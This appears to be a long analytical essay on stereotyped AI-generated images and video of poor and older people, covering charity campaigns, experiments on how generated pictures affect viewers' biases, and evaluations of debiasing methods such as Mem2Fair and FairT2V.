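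View totals are a poor measure of how many people believed a clip, because they count plays rather than people and include viewers who laughed at it or watched it to debunk it. Views also vary widely between copies. 404 Media found at least 30 copies of one Washington video with roughly 2,000 to 5,000 views each, while a single copy that mixed real and generated footage had nearly 200,000, more than 30 of the others combined.

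Comments give a little more evidence of how viewers react, and some are ugly. Under a clip of a Black woman whose benefit card fails, one top comment quoted by HuffPost is "Free ride is over". The commenter may have held that view long before seeing the clip. To find out whether a clip changes anyone's mind, researchers would have to show it to some people and not to others, then ask both groups the same questions.

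## Charity campaigns and the effect of stereotyped pictures on viewers

Charities that generate pictures of poor people usually want to help them, whereas most makers of the fake food-stamp clips wanted views. Some of the charities' pictures still resemble what critics call "poverty porn", pictures that exaggerate suffering to win attention or donations. The evidence on charities is mostly about still images, often of poverty and conflict in poorer countries. The argument about consent applies more widely. A housing charity, for example, could generate a tenant in a damp flat instead of filming a real one.

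### What charities publish

*The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025), a comment in The Lancet Global Health, calls AI-generated pictures of poverty "poverty porn 2.0". Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, has collected over 100 synthetic images from charity campaigns, according to Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*. Plan International, for example, used generated images in a campaign against child marriage. Because Alenichev searched specifically for such pictures, his collection shows that charities use them but not how many do.

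In the clearest video case, the United Nations published a video of AI-generated "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* reports that the UN took the video down after the Guardian contacted it. Viewers can usually tell when actors are re-enacting a crime, but they may mistake a realistic generated scene for real footage.

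Charities can also buy such material ready-made. *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped* (Benest, 2025) describes generated pictures and video clips for sale on stock sites, including skeletal infants, children swimming in waste and white volunteers hugging grateful African children. One picture is advertised as showing a mother "amidst the chaos of war in Africa", but the café behind her is undamaged. The sites label the pictures as AI-generated, so buyers know this. Freepik's chief executive, quoted by PetaPixel, blames customer demand and says nobody can do anything about it.

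*Artificial Authenticity*, a University of East Anglia report from March 2026, has the largest count, covering 171 generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, the World Health Organization and WWF. Poverty was the most common theme (51 images, often featuring children), followed by the environment (35) and human rights (32). Nearly 70% of the images imitated photographs.

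Organisations that fight poverty have to show it somehow, so the large share of poverty images is not in itself a stereotype. Whether those 51 images are stereotyped depends on how the people in them look and what they are doing. According to Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026), the report concludes that the images recreate harmful tropes about poverty, race and vulnerability. A count of the people shown as passive, helping or being helped would make that conclusion easier to check.

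### What people wrote under the pictures

The East Anglia researchers also analysed more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Of these, 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of AI, 122 about technical quality, and only 80 about the humanitarian issue. In its announcement, the university concludes that using AI as a shortcut is "backfiring" and puts trust between charities and the public at risk.

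The comments support the narrower conclusion that generated pictures can become the subject of the conversation. The announcement gives no matching count for ordinary photographs, and comments under a normal charity appeal may also include complaints about executives' pay or foreign aid, so it is unclear whether 80 in 400 is unusually low. The comments came from public threads where people had shared the AI images, and some of those threads probably attracted people because of the AI.

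The categories could also overlap. When WWF Denmark promoted sustainability with energy-intensive AI tools, some members of the public criticized this as "ecocidal". Such comments are about both the ethics of AI and the environment, which is WWF's cause.

Comments also don't measure donations. People can mock a picture and still give money, or dislike it and cancel a monthly payment without commenting. The charity could measure the effect on donations by sending half its supporters an appeal with a photograph and the other half the same appeal with a generated picture. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* (Sadki, 2026) reports that the head of Fairpicture, an organisation concerned with visual ethics, described the situation as a profound crisis of trust. That may be right, but the published evidence is about what people say online.

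Charities had captioned 85% of the images as AI-generated, but people still objected to them. When an image had no label, commenters investigated and argued about whether it was real. The labelled and unlabelled images came from different campaigns by different charities, so comparing them can't show what effect a label would have had on any one campaign.

*Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone* (Bracegirdle, 2026) reports on a survey by The Saltways, a film company that works only for charities, in which more than half of the respondents who used AI imagery did not label it. The survey had 116 respondents, and Charity Digital gives the share of charities using generated images as 16.4%, which matches 19 of the 116. If only 19 respondents used AI imagery, "more than half" could mean as few as ten people.

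The two results are still compatible, because researchers can easily find labelled images but may miss unlabelled ones. The 85% is therefore probably too high as an estimate for the whole sector. Bracegirdle also found that charities were using AI tools to expand and relight real photographs without thinking of this as using AI.

### The argument from consent

The best argument for using generated people in charity campaigns is that photographs can harm the real people they show. A picture of a rape survivor may expose her to revenge or make her relive the attack, and a picture of a hungry child will still be online when he is thirty. Generated people have no privacy to lose, and no relatives can recognise them. In the Saltways survey, protecting beneficiaries' privacy was the most common reason for using generated images, ahead of budgets and deadlines.

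In 2023, Amnesty International illustrated police violence in Colombia with generated images of a screaming girl held by riot police. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Amnesty labelled the images and explained that it did not want to expose real protesters. It quickly withdrew them because critics said they damaged its credibility. An organisation that documents abuses needs people to believe its pictures, and generated images are not evidence of a real arrest, even when they are labelled.

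Sharing testimony may be a better use of generative AI. In December 2025, WoPAI (2025), a women's organisation, announced "Hearing Their Voices", a project that uses generative AI to share accounts from survivors of sexual violence in conflict. If the account is real and the software only disguises the speaker, she can check the result and refuse to release it. This safeguard is missing when a charity types "a survivor in a refugee camp" into a video model, because the video doesn't show a real person's account.

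Charities also have a financial reason to use synthetic images, since a generated picture needs no photographer, flight or security plan. Alenichev told the Guardian that the images attract organisations because they are cheap and "you don't need to bother with consent and everything". Benest points to deep cuts in British and American aid, which have left fundraising teams under pressure to fill the gap.

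### Replies to the argument

Benest's main reply is that a picture of an invented person still portrays a group. A generated picture of a Sudanese mother can harm real Sudanese mothers if viewers come to see them all as helpless. Bracegirdle goes further and argues that replacing a real person with a generated one doesn't protect that person at all. That overstates the case, since a survivor is safer if their face never appears, though using a generated image doesn't reduce the risk to the group.

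Generated imagery also removes the person best placed to object. Someone in a photograph can refuse to pose in the dirtiest room, put on a clean shirt or complain when the charity uses the picture years later, although a mother who depends on the charity for food may not feel free to refuse its photographer. When the picture is generated, nobody can object in these ways, and the people it resembles will probably not see it until it is public.

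Charities can restore some of that control by involving the people they portray. For Breast Cancer Now's "Gallery of Hope", women with incurable breast cancer described the futures they wanted, and the project created photographs of them in those futures. *Artificial authenticity*, an article from Bond, the British network of development charities, recommends letting communities shape the prompts and approve the final images. Benest notes that careful projects of this kind took a lot of money and expertise. A charity that follows this advice therefore loses much of the saving that made generated pictures attractive.

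Another reply is that image models bring back clichés that charities had begun to drop. Earlier research at the University of East Anglia found that charity adverts showed children as helpless victims less often than before, although most of the children were still passive. Generated pictures could reverse that trend because models learn from decades of older photographs. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) describes a Midjourney picture of an elephant as a doctor with a group of children, generated from the prompt "doctors help children in Africa". The prompt did not mention animals, so the elephant came from the model's associations with Africa. A single picture can't show how often this happens.

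In the Spanish survey on depression, Saladie and colleagues found that respondents, about half of whom had a diagnosis of depression, considered generated still images more stereotyped than newspaper and other media images, and more likely to harm people with depression. The generated images came from 2023 models, so a current model might do better. The survey is still stronger evidence than a collection of bad examples, because the respondents judged both kinds of image and many belonged to the group portrayed.

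Photographs and films of real people are not necessarily better than AI-generated ones. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, recalls that Comic Relief faced heavy criticism around 2017 for films of white celebrities visiting poor and war-torn regions. Health Action International's own revised image policy requires pictures of people to be "equitable, accurate, and serve to counter stereotypes". These aims can conflict. For example, if most of the nurses in a clinic are women, a charity has to choose between an accurate picture and one that counters the stereotype.

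A drawing of a survivor hides her identity just as well as a fake photograph and is much less likely to be mistaken for evidence, so protecting privacy doesn't justify making generated pictures look real. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) bans peacekeeping staff, from 1 June 2026, from using photorealistic generated scenes of suffering, even if they show no identifiable person or place. Staff may use clearly stylised pictures when real ones would put someone at risk, after consulting experts and getting permission. For documentary work, the rules recommend older ways to hide a face, such as silhouette, distance and lighting.

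This seems the best answer to the consent argument, and by that standard most of the 171 East Anglia images are in the wrong style. Bond adds that audiences tend to respond better to stylised pictures. But a picture that doesn't deceive viewers can still stereotype people, since a cartoon can show a poor family as dirty and helpless as easily as a photograph can. The UN rules therefore ban stereotyped content in every style, though they don't set out how staff should recognise it.

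### Experiments with generated pictures of people

Showing that these pictures change how viewers think requires experiments that randomly assign which pictures people see. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments on gender, with 1,881 American participants after exclusions. The experiments used still images from the image model Stable Diffusion XL.

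Participants believed they were testing a new image generator. They chose prompts from a list and saw four pictures for each. Most groups saw 48 pictures of people in 12 occupations, six stereotypically male, such as physicist, and six stereotypically female, such as nurse. The researchers controlled how many of the four pictures for each occupation matched the gender stereotype. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and phones.

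Everyone then took a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measured how much faster they were at pairing brilliance with men than with women. A higher score means a stronger association between men and brilliance, and zero means none:

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| At least three of four people match the stereotype | 0.15 | – | – |
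| All four match it | 0.18 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four reverse it | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |

Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the bias in Study 1. The 95% interval for the group that saw only stereotyped pictures rules out an increase in bias of more than 0.16 standard deviations, so a brief look at 48 such pictures had at most a small immediate effect. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants already held the stereotype so firmly that a few more examples made no difference.

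Pictures that reversed the stereotype reduced bias by 0.29 standard deviations in Study 1, a small to medium effect. In Study 2 the reduction was 0.13 compared with the objects-only group, which was not significant, and 0.21 compared with people who saw no pictures, which was barely significant. In Study 3 the effect disappeared. Averaging the three comparisons with the objects-only groups, weighted by sample size, gives a reduction of 0.11, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.23. The paper's abstract emphasises the effect in the first two studies, but the three experiments together do not settle whether these pictures reduce bias.

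Sim and colleagues ran Study 3 in February 2025, shortly after the American presidential inauguration, and suggest that people may have been tired of news about diversity and AI. They had no way to test this. Ordinary chance is a simpler explanation, since a small effect will often fail to appear in groups of about 170. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d is roughly

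n = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.30 requires about 175 people per group, close to what Sim and colleagues planned for, while detecting an effect of 0.11 requires about 1,300 per group.

None of the pictures changed what participants said they believed about men, women and brilliance. People who used image generators more often did express more sexist views, but this is only a correlation. The pictures may have influenced them, or people with such views may be more inclined to use image generators.

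Study 3 also asked participants which policy they would choose for an image generator. 44% wanted it to match the real numbers of men and women in each job, and 32% wanted equal numbers. Only 4% wanted it to reverse the imbalance, although reversed pictures were the only kind that reduced bias in any of the experiments. A developer who reversed the imbalance would be adopting a policy that few participants wanted and that might not reduce bias.

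### Why another experiment found more

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) found that stereotyped pictures increased bias. In its experiment on race, participants saw six generated pictures of Middle Eastern men, either from Stable Diffusion XL or from a more inclusive set, and then answered a question about the group. For each of four questions, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

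People who saw the ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures gave more biased answers to three of the four questions than people who saw no pictures. The inclusive set reduced bias on all four. Both effects appeared after only six pictures, whereas Sim and colleagues found no increase in bias after 48.

The measures probably explain part of the difference. Participants who are asked directly about a group can describe the pictures they have just seen, which is harder to do in a reaction-time test. Familiarity may also matter. American participants have met many men and women at work, but some may know few Middle Eastern men, so six pictures could make up a larger part of what they know about that group.

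If familiarity matters, generated clips could affect views of social housing more than views of old age. Almost everybody knows some older people, but a homeowner may never have been inside a council flat. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this hypothesis.

In the same experiment, the researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. The label made no significant difference to their answers, so people don't seem to discount a stereotype just because they know AI made the picture. The experiment had no group who believed the pictures were photographs, so it can't show how a label affects responses to a charity image that viewers would otherwise think was real.

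Generated faces can also affect how viewers judge real people by comparison. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), raters gave generated faces an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, against 2.99 for photographs of real people. In another experiment, participants assessed job candidates. They advanced 84.8% of profiles with a generated face to interview and 82.5% of those with a real photograph, which was not a significant difference. But after seeing generated faces, participants gave lower ratings to the real candidates who followed, though these candidates were the same in every condition.

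That experiment was about beauty rather than age, but it suggests that a model could harm a group without ever portraying it badly. If video feeds fill up with smooth young faces, real older people could look worse by comparison, and an audit of how the model depicts older people would miss this effect.

### Age in online photographs and résumés

The best evidence on age comes from ordinary photographs. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, Nature, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men on every platform, although American census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work.

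The pattern holds when age is calculated from public birth dates rather than judged by appearance. Among celebrities, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb and 3.3 years younger in pictures from Wikipedia. In a large collection of YouTube clips of celebrities, 33% of the women are labelled young, compared with 20% of the men. Developers train models on many of these collections, which may help to explain why grey-haired women were so rare in the generated office pictures that Leppälampi and colleagues examined.

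The study's abstract emphasises that the age gap is widest for high-status, well-paid jobs, but the correlations are weak, at 0.08 for rated status and 0.11 for earnings. Even the larger one accounts for only about 1% of the variation between occupations.

Guilbeault and colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, 459 of whom finished the experiment. The image group searched Google Images for 22 occupations, uploaded one picture for each, and then estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating the same ages.

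People who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age in a job as 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man for the same job. The pictures did not cause all of this difference, because participants chose which picture to upload, and someone who already imagined librarians as young women would be more likely to pick a young woman. Compared with the control group, estimates were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man, a gap of 2.39 years.

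A stricter analysis takes existing beliefs into account. In the control group, people who thought a job was mostly done by women already guessed an age 2.15 years lower than those who thought it was mostly done by men. In the image group, the gap between pictures of women and pictures of men was 0.84 years wider, and this extra difference seems to come from the pictures themselves. It is a small change for one job, but it came from a single search, and people see pictures of workers every day.

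In an earlier experiment, *Online images amplify gender bias*, people who searched for images of occupations ended up with stronger gender bias than people who searched for written descriptions, and Neuroscience News reports that the difference was still there three days later. Reese (2025), in *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women*, reports 45 minutes of exposure in a related study by Guilbeault, about three times the length of Sim and colleagues' whole experiment. Longer exposure may be one reason why the search experiments found an increase in bias and Sim and colleagues did not.

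The Nature study also had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Invented applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. When ChatGPT scored the résumés out of 100, it favoured older applicants, particularly men. With occupation and name held constant, each additional year of age added only about 0.04 points, or less than one point for a 20-year difference.

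A preference for older applicants can coexist with the ageism found in video audits, because age on a résumé comes with more years of relevant work. We can infer little from this preference about how a model would treat a retired woman with no job to list.

### From these experiments to generated video

No published experiment appears to have measured how generated video of older people, poor people or social housing tenants affects viewers' opinions. The experiments described here used still pictures, and none concerned class. The search experiment in Nature did concern age, but it measured what participants believed about the average age of workers, not whether they thought old people were capable.

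Video might have a stronger effect than stills because it can show causes and outcomes, and a voice adds cues about age and class. But viewers may swipe past a ten-second clip without taking much in, whereas Sim and colleagues' participants had to examine every set of pictures and rate how real it looked. Existing results don't show which of these differences matters more.

These findings suggest that an experiment on older people should measure perceived warmth and competence separately. A sweet clip of a grandmother whose family does everything for her could make viewers like older people more but trust them less to manage a bank account. A single question about attitudes would average the two changes and might show no effect. Researchers could also detect this benevolent ageism by asking viewers to make a practical decision, such as whether a 75-year-old tenant should handle her own repair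 request or have a relative do it.

Older viewers may respond differently because the pictures are about them. A 15-minute experiment can't test stereotype embodiment, the theory that people come to apply ideas about old age to themselves over decades. Research that links ageism to worse health also doesn't show how much generated clips would add to the effect of the adverts, jokes and films that people have already seen.

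The experiments on generated pictures also included few older people. Sim and colleagues found in their second study, but not in their first, that pictures reversing the gender stereotype had more effect on older participants. Only about 16 of the 523 people in the second study were 65 or over, and they were spread across three groups. The result for "older adults" therefore depends mostly on people in their forties and fifties.

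## Tests of methods that reduce stereotypes

Researchers have tried to reduce stereotypes by changing the prompt, the numbers that the text encoder makes from it, or the preferences used to tune the video model. In most tests they counted men and women, and in a few they counted ethnic or age groups. No published test appears to have measured whether a method changes how a video model portrays an older person or a poor home. The prompt "a tenant in a council flat" can still illustrate what each method would do and where it would lack guidance.

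### Asking for an unbiased video

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to avoid stereotypes. Sun and colleagues added a sentence to their Sora prompts for 17 occupations and seven awards: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." A second version said "response" instead of "output". They compared the new clips with the old ones using their embedding test, in which positive scores indicate a lean towards men or European Americans and negative scores a lean towards women or African Americans.

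The scores for jobs associated with men or white people fell close to zero, as intended. But the clips of janitors, postal workers and security guards, which had leaned slightly towards European Americans, now leaned towards African Americans. Clips of nurses and elementary school teachers, which already leaned female, became more so. So did clips of Nobel Peace Prize winners, whose gender score went from −0.10 to −0.23 with one wording and −0.26 with the other.

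The instruction seems to have pushed every score in the same direction, wherever it started. The original race scores averaged 0.93 for the white-associated jobs and 0.27 for the Black-associated ones. If the instruction lowered every score by a hypothetical 0.8, the averages would become 0.13 and −0.53, leaving the second group farther from zero than before. In general, subtracting a fixed amount *c* brings a score closer to zero only if the score was above *c*/2, and moves it farther away if it was below.

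Whether the janitor result is harmful depends partly on what the clips are compared with. About 61% of American janitors are white and 18% are Black, so the new clips moved away from the racial makeup of the real workforce. They also moved towards the stereotype that Black people do low-paid work, and Sun and colleagues count this shift as making the bias worse.

The results also varied with the wording. Across the seven awards, the version with "output" significantly reduced the race scores, but the version with "response" did not. With so few awards, the difference may be due to chance, but a developer could hardly rely on a method whose effect might depend on one word.

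For the prompt "a tenant in a council flat", the added sentence doesn't specify what should change. The model might make the tenant older, change her ethnicity, or change the colour of the kitchen. If its clips already showed too many Black tenants, the results for janitors suggest that the instruction could add more.

Removing a model's instructions may sometimes reduce stereotypes more than adding new ones. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined still-image models that use a language model to read the prompt. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions for interpreting and expanding what the user types, weakened gender associations in the encoded prompts and left fewer words linked to demographic bias in the expanded text. The models built on language models were more biased than the others, but they also followed prompts more closely, so developers have a reason to keep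 them.

### Writing the missing trait into the prompt

A more reliable method is to decide who should appear and put that in the prompt. Chen and colleagues built a system, Mem2Fair, that does this for video and keeps a running count of the results. The developer first sets a target for each concept, such as equal numbers of men and women among doctors. Then, for each request, the system does the following:

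1. It identifies the concept. If the user has already specified the trait, it leaves the prompt alone.
2. It compares the earlier clips of that concept with the target and picks a group that is underrepresented. If the count is already close enough, it picks at random in the target proportions.
3. A language model adds the chosen trait to the prompt.
4. Face-analysis software labels the finished clip, and the system adds that label to the count.

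Suppose a developer wants 20% of council tenants to be 65 or over. Under the tolerance that Chen and colleagues used, any share from 4% to 36% is acceptable. If the first clip shows a woman of 30, the share is 0%, so the second prompt becomes "an older tenant in a council flat". If an older tenant appears, the share rises to 50%, so the third prompt specifies a younger one. That brings the share down to 33%, which is within the tolerance, so the system goes back to picking at random.

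Chen and colleagues published parity scores for gender, which convert into these splits:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, 50 occupations | 83 to 17 | 54 to 46 |
| Wan 2.2, same occupations, detailed prompts | 84 to 16 | 57 to 43 |
| Wan 2.2, 25 new occupations | 86 to 14 | 65 to 35 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 71 to 29 | 53 to 47 |
| Kling 2.6 | 94 to 6 | 57 to 43 |

These are large improvements, and the method works on commercial models because it needs only prompts and finished clips. It reduced quality only slightly. On Wan 2.2, the average of three video quality scores fell from 0.907 to 0.898, and the score for how well clips matched their prompts fell from 0.198 to 0.194.

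Chen and colleagues still got about three quarters of the improvement in parity when they removed the count and the face analysis and only added a random gender to each prompt. The count matters most when a model ignores the added word, because the system detects the failure and prompts the model again.

They also applied three methods designed for still images to Wan 2.2, and none came close. With one of them, FairGen, the average imbalance within occupations was 0.500, the highest value possible with two genders. Every occupation was therefore shown as all men or all women, which was worse than with no remedy.

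Mem2Fair also came closer than the other methods to showing racial and age groups in equal shares. This appears to be the only published test of a method for reducing age bias in a video model, and it covers only who appears in the videos. Since the system doesn't act on prompts that already specify an age, it can't improve how the model shows "an elderly tenant".

The face-analysis software is another weak point because it supplied both the feedback and the final scores. If it mistook many 70-year-old women for middle-aged, the system would keep prompting for older women and still score well.

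### Over-correction

Adding traits without regard to context produces a different kind of error. In February 2024, Google temporarily suspended image generation in Gemini after it had produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, built a test for this problem in still images, using 60 prompts. Twenty leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", and 40 imply one of them, such as "pope" or "samurai". The test has two scores:

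precision = correct labels / labels that appear

recall = correct labels that appear / labels that should appear

A model that shows only male farmers has low recall because it leaves out women, while one that shows female popes has low precision because it includes a group that the prompt rules out.

Most of the nine models tested had high precision and low recall. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall but added unsuitable traits more often than the others. Friedrich and colleagues also tried several remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering towards a random gender and race, whatever the prompt, increased variety but also changed the gender or race of popes. The most effective remedy used a language model to identify which traits the prompt left open, then rewrote only those.

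Age would need the same check. A rewriter could add "in her thirties" to "a tenant in a council flat", which leaves age open, but would be wrong to add it to "a tenant in sheltered housing for over-60s". Longer prompts contain more details like this that a rewriter could contradict. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) found that its rewriting method was unlikely to produce historically false pictures, but sometimes changed what the user had intended when the prompt was very detailed.

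Rewriting prompts to reduce stereotypes can also make images too generic. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, used a language model to score still images against a checklist of stereotypes and to rewrite the prompts. The stereotype score fell by 69% for occupations, 61% for nationalities and 51% for adjectives such as "rude" or "smart". The same checklist guided both the rewriting and the scoring, so some of this drop came from the test's design. The new images were often more generic, and the 17 people interviewed often found the stereotyped images closer to what they expected.

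### Adjusting the text encoding

FairT2V, a method by Zhong and colleagues, changes the numbers computed from the user's prompt but not its wording. The video model needs no retraining because only its input changes. The method has five steps, shown here for age, although the published tests cover only gender.

1. The text encoder turns "a tenant in a council flat" into a vector.
2. It does the same for two reference prompts, "a younger tenant in a council flat" and "an older tenant in a council flat". The developer labels one group the majority and the other the minority.
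3. The software measures the angle between the original vector and each reference. A smaller angle means a closer association.
4. It builds a new vector between the two references, placed closer to the group that the original neglected.
5. The video model uses the new vector for the early stages of noise removal and the original one for the rest.

The new vector in step 4 is

v_new = [ sin(λθ) / sin θ ] · v_maj + [ sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ ] · v_min

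where θ is the angle between the two references. If the original lies at an angle δ_maj from the majority reference and δ_min from the minority one, and is closer to the majority, then

λ = δ_maj / (δ_maj + δ_min)

Suppose the references are 20° apart, and the plain tenant prompt is 8° from "younger" and 16° from "older". Then λ = 8/24, or one third. The new vector is about 13° from "younger" and 7° from "older", so it is closer to "older" by roughly as much as the original was closer to "younger".

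The method depends on correctly identifying which group is the majority. If the prompt is closer to the group labelled as the minority, the published rule makes λ negative. This places the new vector beyond that group's reference and strengthens the prompt's existing lean toward that group.

Step 5 relies on the way a clip forms. The early stages settle who is in the picture and the later ones refine the details. The method switches back to the original vector at step

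T_switch = T · sigmoid(1 − cos(v, v_new))

where *T* is the total number of steps. Since 1 − cos is never negative, the result is always at least half of *T*. For vectors as close as those in the tenant example, it is barely more than half, so the correction would cover about 25 of the 50 steps.

In the test on Open-Sora, human annotators labelled 60 clips for each of four jobs. The table shows the share of clips with the more common gender, calculated from the published scores. It also includes FairDiff, a simpler method that randomly adds "male person" or "female person" to the prompt.

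| Job | Unaltered | FairT2V | FairDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% | 79% | 58% |
| Doctor | 96% | 68% | about 50% |
| Nurse | 99% | 71% | 61% |
| Teacher | 63% | 62% | 56% |

Adding a word at random brought the split for every job closer to even than the geometric method did. Zhong and colleagues argue that FairDiff over-corrects for teachers, but that result comes from the automatic labels, which also show that FairT2V made the teachers less balanced. The human labels don't support either finding.

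The argument for FairT2V therefore depends on the quality of its clips. It scored higher than the unaltered model for all four jobs on a measure of how good a clip looks, while FairDiff scored lower than the unaltered model for three. FairDiff also did much worse than FairT2V on Fréchet Video Distance, which compares a set of clips with a reference set. The unaltered model has no score on that measure, which suggests that its clips were the reference. If so, any remedy would score worse for changing who appears. In a separate study with 24 participants per task, participants most often ranked FairT2V's clips above those of two other remedies.

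The evidence on steadiness between frames is weaker. The similarity between frames stayed at about 0.99 with FairT2V, but two frames can be that similar even if the face changes slightly. Switching back to the original vector partway through did not change this similarity, but it reduced the Fréchet distance by 7% to 9%. A better check would count how often the apparent age or gender changes within a clip, as VideoBiasEval does for gender and ethnicity.

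The reference prompts could cause a further problem for the council flat. The new vector is made entirely from "younger tenant" and "older tenant", so it also includes whatever else the encoder associates with an older tenant. If that includes an armchair and a dim room, correcting the tenant's age would also add the armchair and darken the flat.

### Changing the preference data

A developer who controls a model's training can correct the model itself. *From Preferences to Prejudice* trained its man-favouring and woman-favouring reward models on 2.94 million comparisons between generated pictures of a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. In one version of the data the picture of the man was always marked as preferred, and in the other the picture of the woman was.

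Tuning with the woman-favouring reward model reduced the share of men from 90% to 65%. The effect varied by ethnicity. After tuning, men made up about 55% of the people in clips when the prompt specified an East Asian person, and about 70% when it specified a Black person.

The shift in gender balance also varied by activity. Baking, sleeping and sweeping were among the activities that shifted towards women. A model could therefore show equal numbers of women and men overall while showing women mostly at home, and a developer who checked only the overall numbers would miss this pattern.

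The researchers chose not to train a balanced reward model, arguing that a neutral signal would reinforce the existing imbalance. Under the standard formula for preference tuning, however, a neutral signal would leave the imbalance unchanged. If men outnumber women 9 to 1 and clips of both get equal rewards, the ratio stays at 9 to 1. To reach an even split, clips of women would have to score higher by β · ln 9, or about 2.2β, where β sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. The researchers suggest looking for the mix of data that gives the most balanced model, but they don't test any mixes.

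For the council flat, the developer would generate pictures of older and younger tenants and mark those of older tenants as winners. By the same formula, raising the share of older tenants from 10% to 20% would take a score advantage of about 0.8β. The developer would need to check the pictures first. If the image model drew most of the older tenants in gloomy rooms, the reward model could learn to score gloomy rooms higher, and the video model would then produce more of them for tenants of every age.

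### Age in image models

Several recent methods for still images address age, but they define old age differently. *LightFair* (2025), which adjusts the text encoder, reduced age bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.65 to 0.34. It counts people as old from 39, whereas *FairImagen* (2025) uses three age groups, the oldest starting at about 56, and *DebFilter* (2026) uses 60. A model could therefore do well on LightFair's test by showing 45-year-olds and still leave out pensioners.

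*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) corrects gender, race and age together. It reduced a joint bias score from 0.45 to 0.05, but that score doesn't show how much of the drop concerns age. The method is also designed to leave the rest of the picture unchanged, since such corrections can alter it.

*DebFilter* finds the direction of ageing by adding "old" to a prompt, so that "a barista making latte" becomes "an old barista making latte", and applies the difference to new pictures. This changed people's clothes as well as their hair and wrinkles, but the backgrounds stayed the same. Viewers judge class largely by clothes, so an age correction could unintentionally make a tenant look poorer or richer. The unchanged background is an advantage, since the tenant's flat wouldn't decay as the tenant aged.

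Other methods could in principle handle class. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that steers noise removal away from a biased concept, and reports success with gender, ethnicity and age for nurses, firefighters and CEOs. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) defines a trait by a pair of text prompts and steers a batch of images towards chosen proportions. To apply this to class, a developer could use the pair "a well-kept council flat" and "a run-down council flat", but would have to choose the proportions.

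### What a fair picture of poverty would be

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) distinguishes measuring a bias from setting a standard of fairness. For gender, researchers usually take an even split as the standard, and critics can propose a different ratio. There is no comparable standard for poverty, such as an agreed level of how tired, cheerful or untidy people should look across 100 clips of council tenants.

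Part of the problem can be measured. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) found that light-skinned people made up over two thirds of the still images for high-status jobs such as doctor and CEO, while images for lower-status jobs showed more dark-skinned people. A developer can weaken this link between race and class by setting skin-tone targets for each job, but a janitor of any skin colour could still look dirty and defeated. The test by Friedrich and colleagues includes the prompt "poor person" but scores only gender and race, so a model could get a perfect score with a varied group of people who all look wretched.

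Housing conditions can also be counted. Suppose a survey finds visible damp in 5% of council flats, and a developer uses that as the target for a system like Mem2Fair. The parity score for a target other than equal shares is

parity = 1 − (½ · Σ |p_i − π_i|) / (1 − smallest π_i)

where p_i is the share that appears and π_i is the target. A model that never showed damp would score 1 − 0.05/0.95, or about 0.95. That is higher than the 0.917 that Mem2Fair achieved for gender on Wan 2.2. A model could thus erase a hardship completely and look fairer than one that had nearly balanced men and women.

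Preference data raises the same problem, because an annotator comparing two videos of a council tenant's home has to mark either the damp flat or the dry one as better. The model learns to leave out signs of poverty if annotators always choose the dry flat, and to show every council tenant living in squalor if they always choose the damp one.

A workable rule might be to show damp whenever the prompt mentions it. When the prompt mentions only a council flat, the clips should vary, and damp should appear in some of them without being the main thing they show about the tenant. This rule doesn't settle how the tenant behaves. She might be cleaning the wall, crying beside it or phoning the council, and no housing survey records which is typical.

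### Asking the people portrayed

*From Preferences to Prejudice* calls for consulting affected communities about such goals, partly because the same tuning method could be used to exclude a group. The interviews by Barve and colleagues suggest why general users can't replace those communities. If viewers recognise a stereotype more easily than a realistic picture, a panel of homeowners might well choose the grim flat as the better match for "council tenant".

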